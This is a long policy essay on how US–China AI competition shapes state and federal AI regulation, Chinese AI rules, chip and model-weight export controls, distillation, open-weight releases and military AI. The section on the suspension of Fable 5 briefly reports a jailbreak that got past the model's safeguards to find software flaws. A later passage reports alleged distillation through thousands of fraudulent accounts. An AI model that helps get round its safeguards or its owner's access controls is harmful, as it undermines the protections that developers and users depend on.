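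Much of the American evidence comes from companies' submissions on the Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and argued that burdensome state laws could weaken national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models. It also had a commercial reason to ask, since fifty sets of state rules cost more to follow than one. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, writes in *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, often uses the race to argue for whatever incentive or exemption he wants at the moment. Charles Ess had predicted this use of China in the 2020 canvassing.

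Abiri says the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions are true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and getting there first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

He disputes the first with measurements of how quickly China caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China at the time. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China.

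These figures are almost two years old and probably exaggerate how close the two countries were. A test has a maximum score, so the gap has to shrink once the leader gets near it, and votes on chatbot answers are a poor measure of hacking or research ability. The figures also don't refute Aschenbrenner's argument, which relied on a lead that only had to last through an intelligence explosion. They are better evidence against sacrificing safety for ordinary commercial leads, which competitors seem to erase quickly.

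On the second assumption, Abiri cites cases in which rules did not slow an industry, or even helped it. After Congress reformed American drug regulation in 1992 and again later, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut by 58% the time it needed to clear outside data for use. A British scheme that let financial firms test products under a regulator's supervision shortened authorization by 40%.

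Most of this evidence comes from outside AI, and some of it supports a narrower claim than Abiri's. The drug figures show that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but a company with a new medicine still waits ten months. IBM adopted its data standards as part of its own governance programme. Abiri also admits that regulation can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking law, which added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and hit small banks hardest. The evidence refutes the claim that all oversight is ruinous, but it doesn't show how much a mandatory test of a frontier model would cost its developer.

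These two replies are also in some tension. If leads last only a few months, the delay from a three-month review can determine who is ahead. Abiri's best answer is that such a short lead is worth less, so there is less to lose by waiting.

The third assumption is the hardest to test. Abiri expects lightly governed AI to help propagandists and hackers first, then people who want biological weapons, and eventually to produce systems that nobody controls. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt also depends on whether those dangers outweigh the advantage of being first.

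### What became of the order against state laws

Abiri could be right about the dangers of deregulation even if talk of an AI race doesn't cause it. American state AI laws are a good test of whether it does, because the federal government has spent more than a year trying to stop them, citing competition with China.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 after both parties and several Republican governors objected.

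Trump then acted alone, signing an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. "There's only going to be one winner here," he said at the signing, and he named the United States and China as the likely candidates. A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Farmer (2026) explains in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* that states can go on enforcing their laws until a court blocks them. So Trump relied on indirect pressure. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list could lose their share of an estimated $21 billion left over from a federal broadband programme (Mondaq, *March 2026*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was to explain when federal law overrides state rules that make a model alter "truthful outputs".

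A year later the pressure had achieved little. The commission's statement was due in March 2026, but the commission released only a draft for comment, in July. In June the Associated Press found no sign that the administration had withheld money from any state and no sign of a federal lawsuit, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The finding about lawsuits seems to be a mistake, since the Justice Department had joined a case against Colorado in April.

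The order has come closest to success in Colorado. The state's 2024 law required reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in areas such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the Justice Department supported it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people about automated decisions and let them correct mistakes. But industry had fought the original law from the beginning and had already won a delay. The Justice Department's case was also about discrimination, since it argued that companies would have to take race and sex into account to comply. Rules on software for decisions such as lending also seem unlikely to affect which country reaches AGI first.

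Other states kept legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order. The act requires developers of the largest models to have protocols for preventing catastrophes such as a biological attack or a major power outage, as does a California law that took effect in January 2026. The California law also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by adding an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. It passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes, and by October Addicting Info counted Illinois among the states with such laws.

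So the race does not generally stop regulation, though it may weaken it. The Associated Press notes that state lawmakers have retreated from broader bills after governors vetoed or blocked them as too hard on the industry. The laws passed since then mainly require developers to document and disclose their precautions, and California's penalties reach only $1 million per violation. Fear of losing to China may have contributed to the retreat, but governors of states with many technology companies have other reasons to go easy on them.

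Congress may now set minimum rules for AI developers that states can exceed, instead of limiting what states can require. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026 one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, called for a version that would keep stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Her party takes control of the House in January.

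In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, 43% called US leadership in AI extremely or very important, so state politicians are not defying a public that is desperate to win. In the same survey, 36% said China was ahead and 12% said the United States was, although Trump had told reporters six months earlier that America was winning "by a lot". Another 18% thought the two countries were about equal, and 33% were not sure.

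Democrats and people who lean Democratic were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% against 30%), but less likely to put great importance on American leadership (34% against 54%). The gap between age groups was wider, with leadership mattering a great deal to 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of adults under 30. The published results do not show how much safety people would give up for a lead, so they leave open whether voters would accept Trump's bargain. They do suggest that the race matters less to the public than to politicians.

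### Binding rules in China

Abiri makes a more limited claim about Beijing, and warns that the evidence is circumstantial because Chinese officials deliberate in private. His main evidence is the rules on public generative AI services that China issued in July 2023. Regulators dropped the draft's requirement that every service get a licence before launch, as well as a requirement for truthful output that no developer could have met. Reuters judged the final rules far less onerous, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks such leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over their American and European competitors.

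China still requires companies to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and make their models respect "core socialist values". Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, had to delay its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Later applicants waited less, often only weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. China had already been restraining its AI companies for more than a year when David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, claimed in January 2025 that it would "obviously" not restrain them as Biden's order had restrained American ones. In July 2026 China added rules on human-like AI services.

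Beijing seems willing to simplify procedures to move faster, but it has kept control over models' output. That counts against the strong claim that the rivalry determines everything, since the party put control of information first even when this delayed a leading Chinese company. It is weaker evidence that China takes precautions against disaster, because a regulator who checks a chatbot for forbidden political opinions may learn nothing about whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

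### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fear of foreigners can also lead governments to tighten control over AI companies. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than sort its users by nationality.

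Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to selected users. Gold's *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (2026) reports that the directive came from the Commerce Department. It was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

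Officials cited national security but gave Anthropic no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor software flaws. The flaws were already public, and Anthropic said other available models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

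The stated reason for the ban was that hostile actors might get past the safeguards. Anthropic's statement does not mention China, and the ban applied equally to a British engineer in California and a Chinese engineer in Shanghai. Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The ban is hard to attribute to the US–China race, though it clearly treated an AI model as a strategic asset.

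The government soon relented, first letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos and then lifting the controls on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised in turn to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Trump had recently asked, but not required, companies to share models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days early. Anthropic evidently found the request more persuasive after eighteen days without its best products. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the federal government's power to turn off its models gave it far more leverage than California had with its $1 million penalties.

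This is a problem for Abiri's thesis, since security fears led the administration to one of its most far-reaching interventions in AI. The intervention is also a poor substitute for the rules he wants, because developers can't prepare for a letter that arrives on a Friday evening without explaining what is wrong, as they could for a published standard.

Biden's officials had tried a published standard. In January 2025 the Commerce Department required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times the compute needed to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. The department wanted to prevent uses including weapons of mass destruction, hacking and mass surveillance, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Companies that welcome competition with China as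 an argument against regulation objected when it was used to justify this rule. A vice president of Nvidia said that the rule was "anti-China" in name only and would do nothing for American security.

The rule also had a large gap. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), it exempted any model whose weights were already public, and any closed model trained with less compute than the largest public model. If a Chinese company published a large enough model, American developers could export closed models trained with less compute. Trump's officials never enforced the rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they rescinded it in November 2026 in a regulation that instead restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

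## How chip controls change what China builds

Chips are the US government's main source of leverage over Chinese AI because very few companies can supply advanced ones. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the advanced AI chips on the open market, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. So China can't quickly replace these chips, however much it spends.

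How much a chip helps depends on what it is used for. Nvidia's published specifications show this for four chips that recur in the history of the controls.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations a second (16-bit) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Link to nearby chips (gigabytes a second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 | Banned since 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
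| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 | Halted in April 2025, allowed again in July |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 | By licence since January 2026 |

Training depends mainly on arithmetic, so a developer using H20s needs nearly seven times as many chips as one using H100s to finish in the same time. But a chip that is poor for training can still be good for running a chatbot, because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to write each token. An H20 can read the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, about 57 times a second, compared with 48 for an H100, so it can answer a single user slightly faster. Arithmetic matters more when a chip serves many users at once.

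### From the H800 to the H200

The United States began restricting exports of Nvidia's best chips to China in August 2022, and a general rule followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes these rules, said the aim was to limit both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make chips "critical for military advantage". The rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links to stay under the second limit and sold the resulting chip as the H800.

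A year later BIS closed that gap and extended the controls to Chinese companies' overseas branches and to several Middle Eastern countries (Business Standard, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*). Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less computing power. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* tightened the rules on chipmaking tools, including some made abroad with American technology, and on the fast memory that AI chips need. China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

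The next gap was in the factories. Chips that TSMC had made for another customer had ended up in the AI processors of Huawei, which was on an American blacklist. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of additional due diligence measures for advanced computing integrated circuits* (2025) therefore made chip factories and packaging companies check more carefully who their customers were. Biden's January 2025 rule on model weights also set up worldwide licensing for chips, but Trump's officials announced that May that they would not enforce it. Until they replaced it eighteen months later, a data centre in Singapore could buy the best Nvidia chips without a licence and rent them to a Chinese company.

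Trump's policy on direct sales changed several times. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how his administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December he said approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, which does almost seven times as much arithmetic as the H20. The January 2026 rule put conditions on these sales. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?*, shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the US government would collect a 25% tariff.

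Chinese companies applied for 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it sought, while Tencent got everything it asked for.

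Beijing then held up the imports. About ten companies had American permission by May, but none had received a chip, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and said most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, although several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

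The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. In the previous quarter, these sales were less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Sales for the two quarters come to less than $6,000 per stored chip, while one H200 in an unofficial server costs more than $100,000. Either Nvidia or a middleman still owned most of the stockpile, or the estimate is too high. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. She did not explain why, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

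### The November rule on rented computing

By then Washington was trying to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they could not buy. BIS issued its rule on 16 November 2026, after a long delay. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted Nvidia chips to China.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies computing power with a "total processing performance" above 12 million. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot stay under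 the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of ten connected sites.

The rule also covers chips already in place. According to National Law Review, the operator of a data centre in Malaysia needs permission to switch from local to Chinese customers. Centres that already provide Chinese companies with more than the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, except those to American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. New limits on chip factories make it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

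The rule covers only foreign data centres, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. It also exempts computing used only to recommend content, such as videos. The largest of these foreign centres earn most of their revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Inspectors would have to work out whether identical chips are being used to recommend videos or to train a language model.

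Nobody knows how strictly the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring Huang back, which it did on 23 November. The same day, the department blacklisted Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*.

### Making each chip do more

Chinese developers have responded to the controls mainly by making their models more efficient, turning to domestic chips, renting or smuggling foreign ones, and training their models on the outputs of American models. But companies with plenty of chips do some of these things too, so the controls may have had little effect on those practices.

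DeepSeek's V3 is the best-documented case of efficient design. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slowed links. V3 is a "mixture of experts": most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. As a result, the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, according to the estimate 6ND with N counting only the parameters in use. If every token used all the parameters, training would have taken about 18 times as much arithmetic.

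But the experts are on different chips, so the chips have to send tokens to one another. Each of these layers has 256 experts to choose from, spread over eight machines of eight chips each, and a token needs eight of them. DeepSeek measured about 160 gigabytes a second between chips in the same machine, but only 50 between machines. If the router chose experts at random, a token would need 5.3 machines on average:

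8 × (1 − 0.34) ≈ 5.3

where 0.34 is the chance that none of the eight experts is on a given machine. DeepSeek allowed at most four machines per token, which is about a quarter less traffic on the slow links than random routing would produce. Once a token reaches a machine, the fast links pass it on to the right chips. They are 3.2 times as fast, so a token can reach about three experts in each machine without extra delay, or almost 13 across four machines. It needs only eight. Even with this design, 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip had to manage traffic instead of doing arithmetic.

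The export controls don't explain all of this. The links between DeepSeek's machines were no slower than those in many American clusters of H100s, where a limit on machines would also help. The controls affected the links inside each machine, which Nvidia cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. (These figures count both directions, so an H800 can send at most 200, and DeepSeek got 160 in practice.) In a later paper on V3's hardware, DeepSeek says it avoided splitting single layers across several chips during training because the slower links made that inefficient. That choice is much better evidence that the controls changed the design.

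I think the chip shortage made DeepSeek adopt known methods sooner and tune them more carefully, but the company probably would have used a mixture of experts anyway. Google researchers published a mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, and the French company Mistral released the weights of one in 2023, though neither company faced a chip shortage. Efficiency also saves money, whether or not chips are scarce. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million, assuming $2 an hour for each chip and leaving out earlier research and failed experiments.

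### Chinese chips

Chinese-made chips are a clearer result of the controls, though companies have been slow to rely on them. China's leading laboratories kept using Nvidia hardware for their flagship models despite government pressure, especially in early training, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. DeepSeek is now training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, people familiar with the work say. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

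Alibaba might have wanted its own AI chips even without chip controls, to avoid paying Nvidia's prices. Google and Amazon, which also run large cloud businesses, both design their own, and Google has done so since the mid-2010s. DeepSeek has no large cloud business, and if it could freely buy the best Nvidia chips, it would have far less reason to train a flagship model on hardware its engineers know less well.

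Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand. It plans to produce about 750,000 of its latest chip this year. Even if each were as good as an H200, that would cover less than a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that Chinese companies sought from Nvidia and AMD in six months, though they may have asked for more than they needed, as buyers often do when they expect rationing. Huawei has put many of its chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The centre is one of China's largest, but it has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The shortage is due in large part to American controls on chipmaking tools, which leave Chinese factories without enough good machines to fill their orders.

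### Rented and smuggled chips

Until November, renting chips abroad was the easiest way for Chinese companies to use those that China could not import. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates that foreign data centres supply a fifth of all China's AI computing, and a third of the computing suitable for training the most advanced models, or the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. The second share is larger because rented chips sit in bigger clusters. Using a different method, an October study by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a third of all China's AI computing by the end of 2027.

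These are model estimates, and ChinaTalk warns readers not to treat its own as definitive. Its earlier estimate, from April, was that remote access made up more than a third of China's computing. But Chinese companies have confirmed that renting matters to them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay his company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

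Export controls explain why Chinese companies locate computing power abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance can afford to build data centres in China, yet they applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without a decision. Renting alone is little evidence of the controls' effect, because OpenAI and Anthropic also rent much of their computing power.

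Smuggling is harder to measure. Last year, federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In another case, prosecutors charged three people tied to a California company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, though many may have stayed in data centres where Chinese companies could legally rent them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed six leading models from four Chinese laboratories and thinks they show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle.

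Prices suggest that smugglers cannot meet demand. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on mainland China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that China had built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, but that these fell far short of its training needs.

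### Learning from American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only an account with access to the strong model, not the model's weights. If the strong model's owner is trying to prevent distillation, the developer may need several thousand accounts.

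DeepSeek's report on R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, shows how well training a model on another model's output can work. The company tried two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model solved 47% of the questions in a 2024 American mathematics competition after learning by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and 72.6% after learning from examples produced with R1. DeepSeek was copying its own model, which is ordinary and legitimate, but the result explains why a developer with few chips would want to copy someone else's.

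American companies say that Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American models on a large scale. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though text from the web might have contained some. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, and outsiders cannot check its figures against its records.

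At about 1,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would amount to 16 billion tokens, or roughly 0.1% of the text used to train V3. So distillation does not replace the first stage of training, which still takes thousands of chips, but it can save a developer much of the later work of finding out how to make a model reason or write software. Developers without a chip shortage distil too. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University built a model called Alpaca by training one of Meta's models on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, because doing so was cheap. A shortage makes distillation more attractive, but Chinese developers would have had a reason to try it even with all the chips they wanted.

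### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, including DeepSeek's R1 and most of Alibaba's Qwen family. People often describe this as a response to the controls, but companies can have other reasons to publish their models. Meta began giving away its Llama models in 2023, while it was buying hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so it lost little by publishing them. Mistral used open models to win attention as a newcomer.

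Chinese companies have similar commercial reasons for releasing open models. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and businesses that build products on its Qwen models may well rent its servers to run them. It has kept some of its largest models, including Qwen3-Max, closed so it can charge for access. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that a closed model would give only a temporary advantage, and that publishing research helped attract talented people. Another reason, which has more to do with the rivalry than with chips, is that foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company can run an open model on their own machines.

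The state encouraged open models but did not start the trend. It seems to have adopted a commercial practice once it saw how useful the practice was. China's 2021 five-year plan mentioned open-source software in general terms. Alibaba had been publishing Qwen weights for two years by August 2025, when the AI Plus guidelines told universities to consider giving students credit for open-source work. Xi's offers of open-source AI to developing countries came after that.

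A chip shortage could still encourage a company to publish its models, because other people can then run them on their own computers. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions shortly after it released its Kimi K3 model in July, and people who ran K3 on their own hardware did not have to wait. But ByteDance faced the same export controls and kept its main Doubao models closed. Baidu was also short of chips, and its chief executive defended closed models until DeepSeek's success made that position hard to maintain. Baidu published its ERNIE 4.5 models in June 2025. If the shortage were the main reason companies publish their models, we would expect ByteDance and Baidu to have done so much earlier.

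The controls therefore deserve only a small part of the credit, or the blame, for China's open models.

### Do the controls preserve a lead or speed up self-reliance?

*Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026) describes a split in Washington over chip sales to China. Huang and other business figures close to Trump want to sell China good American chips so that it has less reason to learn to make its own. China hawks in both parties want to cut off China's access to the chips used for the leading models.

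Paul Triolo, a consultant who has long followed Chinese technology policy, makes the most detailed case that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. He says Chinese chipmakers used to prefer proven foreign tools, and their customers preferred proven foreign chips, so domestic suppliers had little chance to improve by working with demanding buyers. In his account, the controls pushed those buyers to domestic suppliers. DeepSeek's work with Huawei fits this account well. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, also thinks tighter controls could make Chinese companies take domestic chips more seriously, though she expects it "to take a while".

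Evidence from 2026 is also a problem for Huang's side. When Washington offered H200s, Beijing held most of them back, and it reportedly wanted companies to use Chinese processors for running models even if they trained on Nvidia's. So selling chips to China did not persuade its government to stop replacing them with Chinese ones. Triolo could reply that by 2026 Beijing had learned from four years of controls not to depend on American suppliers, but Xi was already calling for China to lead in core AI technologies in 2018. The controls probably influenced companies, which would rather have bought from Nvidia, more than the government, which already wanted them to buy Chinese chips.

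Self-reliance also depends on supply. A ban on chip sales gives Huawei more customers, but Huawei needs chipmaking tools to supply them, and separate American controls keep many of those tools out of China. If Washington had restricted chips but not chipmaking equipment, Triolo's prediction would probably have come true much sooner. With both controls in place, China is still at least ten years behind in making the best chips, according to the Wall Street Journal.

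The case that chip controls preserve the US lead is stronger, at least for the next few years. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that shortages had repeatedly slowed their research and model releases in the past year. ChinaTalk estimates that the November rule could put China about six months further behind in frontier computing by the end of 2028. That would require the rule to stop roughly half of China's rented computing, since each tenth it stops adds a little over a month in ChinaTalk's model. The gap in what models can do would be smaller, because China can still distil American models, steal their weights or learn from published research.

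Maintaining the US lead also risks Chinese retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS issued the rule, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *China warns Nvidia's Jensen Huang comeback doesn't end 'malicious' risks from US* in The Straits Times notes that Beijing had suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony under a trade truce that expires on 10 January, and that the suspension was due to end on 27 November. Beijing could therefore retaliate simply by letting the suspension lapse.

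DeepSeek's V5 will be a useful test of Triolo's view. If DeepSeek trains V5 mainly on Huawei's chips and the model comes close to the best American ones, then Chinese hardware is good enough for frontier training. DeepSeek would still need enough chips to serve the people who want to use V5. Since mid-November, the company has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, because it needs the computing power for training.

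## How the rivalry shapes military AI and the risk of war

If rivalry with China directs any part of American AI development, it most likely directs military AI. The US government gave military reasons, among others, for restricting chip exports in October 2022. Armed forces also have a stronger reason than companies to copy a rival, because adopting AI too slowly may lose them a war rather than customers.

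### What the armed forces want from AI

Commanders want to act before the enemy does. Much of the delay in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, comes from people sorting through more data than they can read. U.S. Space Force's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (2026) describes a two-week American experiment in which software did the heavy data processing and people made the decisions. The Air Force, judging its own programme, concluded that this can "significantly accelerate the joint kill chain".

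Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. Militaries want them because they can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and because one soldier can send out many at once. In Ukraine, drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Human pilots steer most of those drones, so the figure is better evidence of the value of cheap aircraft than of AI.

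AI also helps with work done long before a battle. Intelligence agencies use it to search satellite photographs, drone video and intercepted messages. In cyber operations, it can find flaws in an enemy's software, and defenders can use it to find and fix flaws in their own. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed, but a defender who owns the software can search it first.

### An American command and a Chinese concept

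On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. He wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of the Army or Navy, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The command does not exist yet, and the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* calls it a concept. Hegseth's memorandum of the same day set up Project Agincourt, which is supposed to prepare the command by 1 October 2027. Trump can establish the command himself, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and its budget powers may require a new law.

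The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, repeated the 2027 date in a letter of 19 October. They also promised that exercises and combat would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The command is separate from the regional one that a Marine general set up in April, which is described in U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

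DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 fiscal year, compared with $225.9 million the year before. Project Agincourt's parent office now oversees the group.

China is only part of the explanation for this. Hegseth's speech relied mainly on the lessons of Ukraine and on the slowness of American weapons buying, and any large army would have noticed both. The link to China was much clearer in 2023, when Biden's Pentagon started the Replicator initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems and offset China's greater numbers of ships and missiles. It is also visible in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, which promises to extend the American lead. (The Trump administration has renamed the Defense Department.)

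Xi told the Chinese Communist Party's congress in October 2022 to speed up the development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces. The Pentagon's annual reports on the People's Liberation Army (PLA) describe its core concept as "multi-domain precision warfare". The PLA would connect its sensors and weapons in one network, use AI to find weak points in the way American forces operate, and strike those points from land, sea, air, space or cyberspace. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. Much of what outsiders know about these plans comes from American officials and analysts, and the plans are poor evidence of what Chinese units can do.

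### Less time to decide

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. In that time, officers must detect the launch, decide whether it is real, and reach a leader who can choose a response. AI could also shorten the time to make decisions in conventional fighting.

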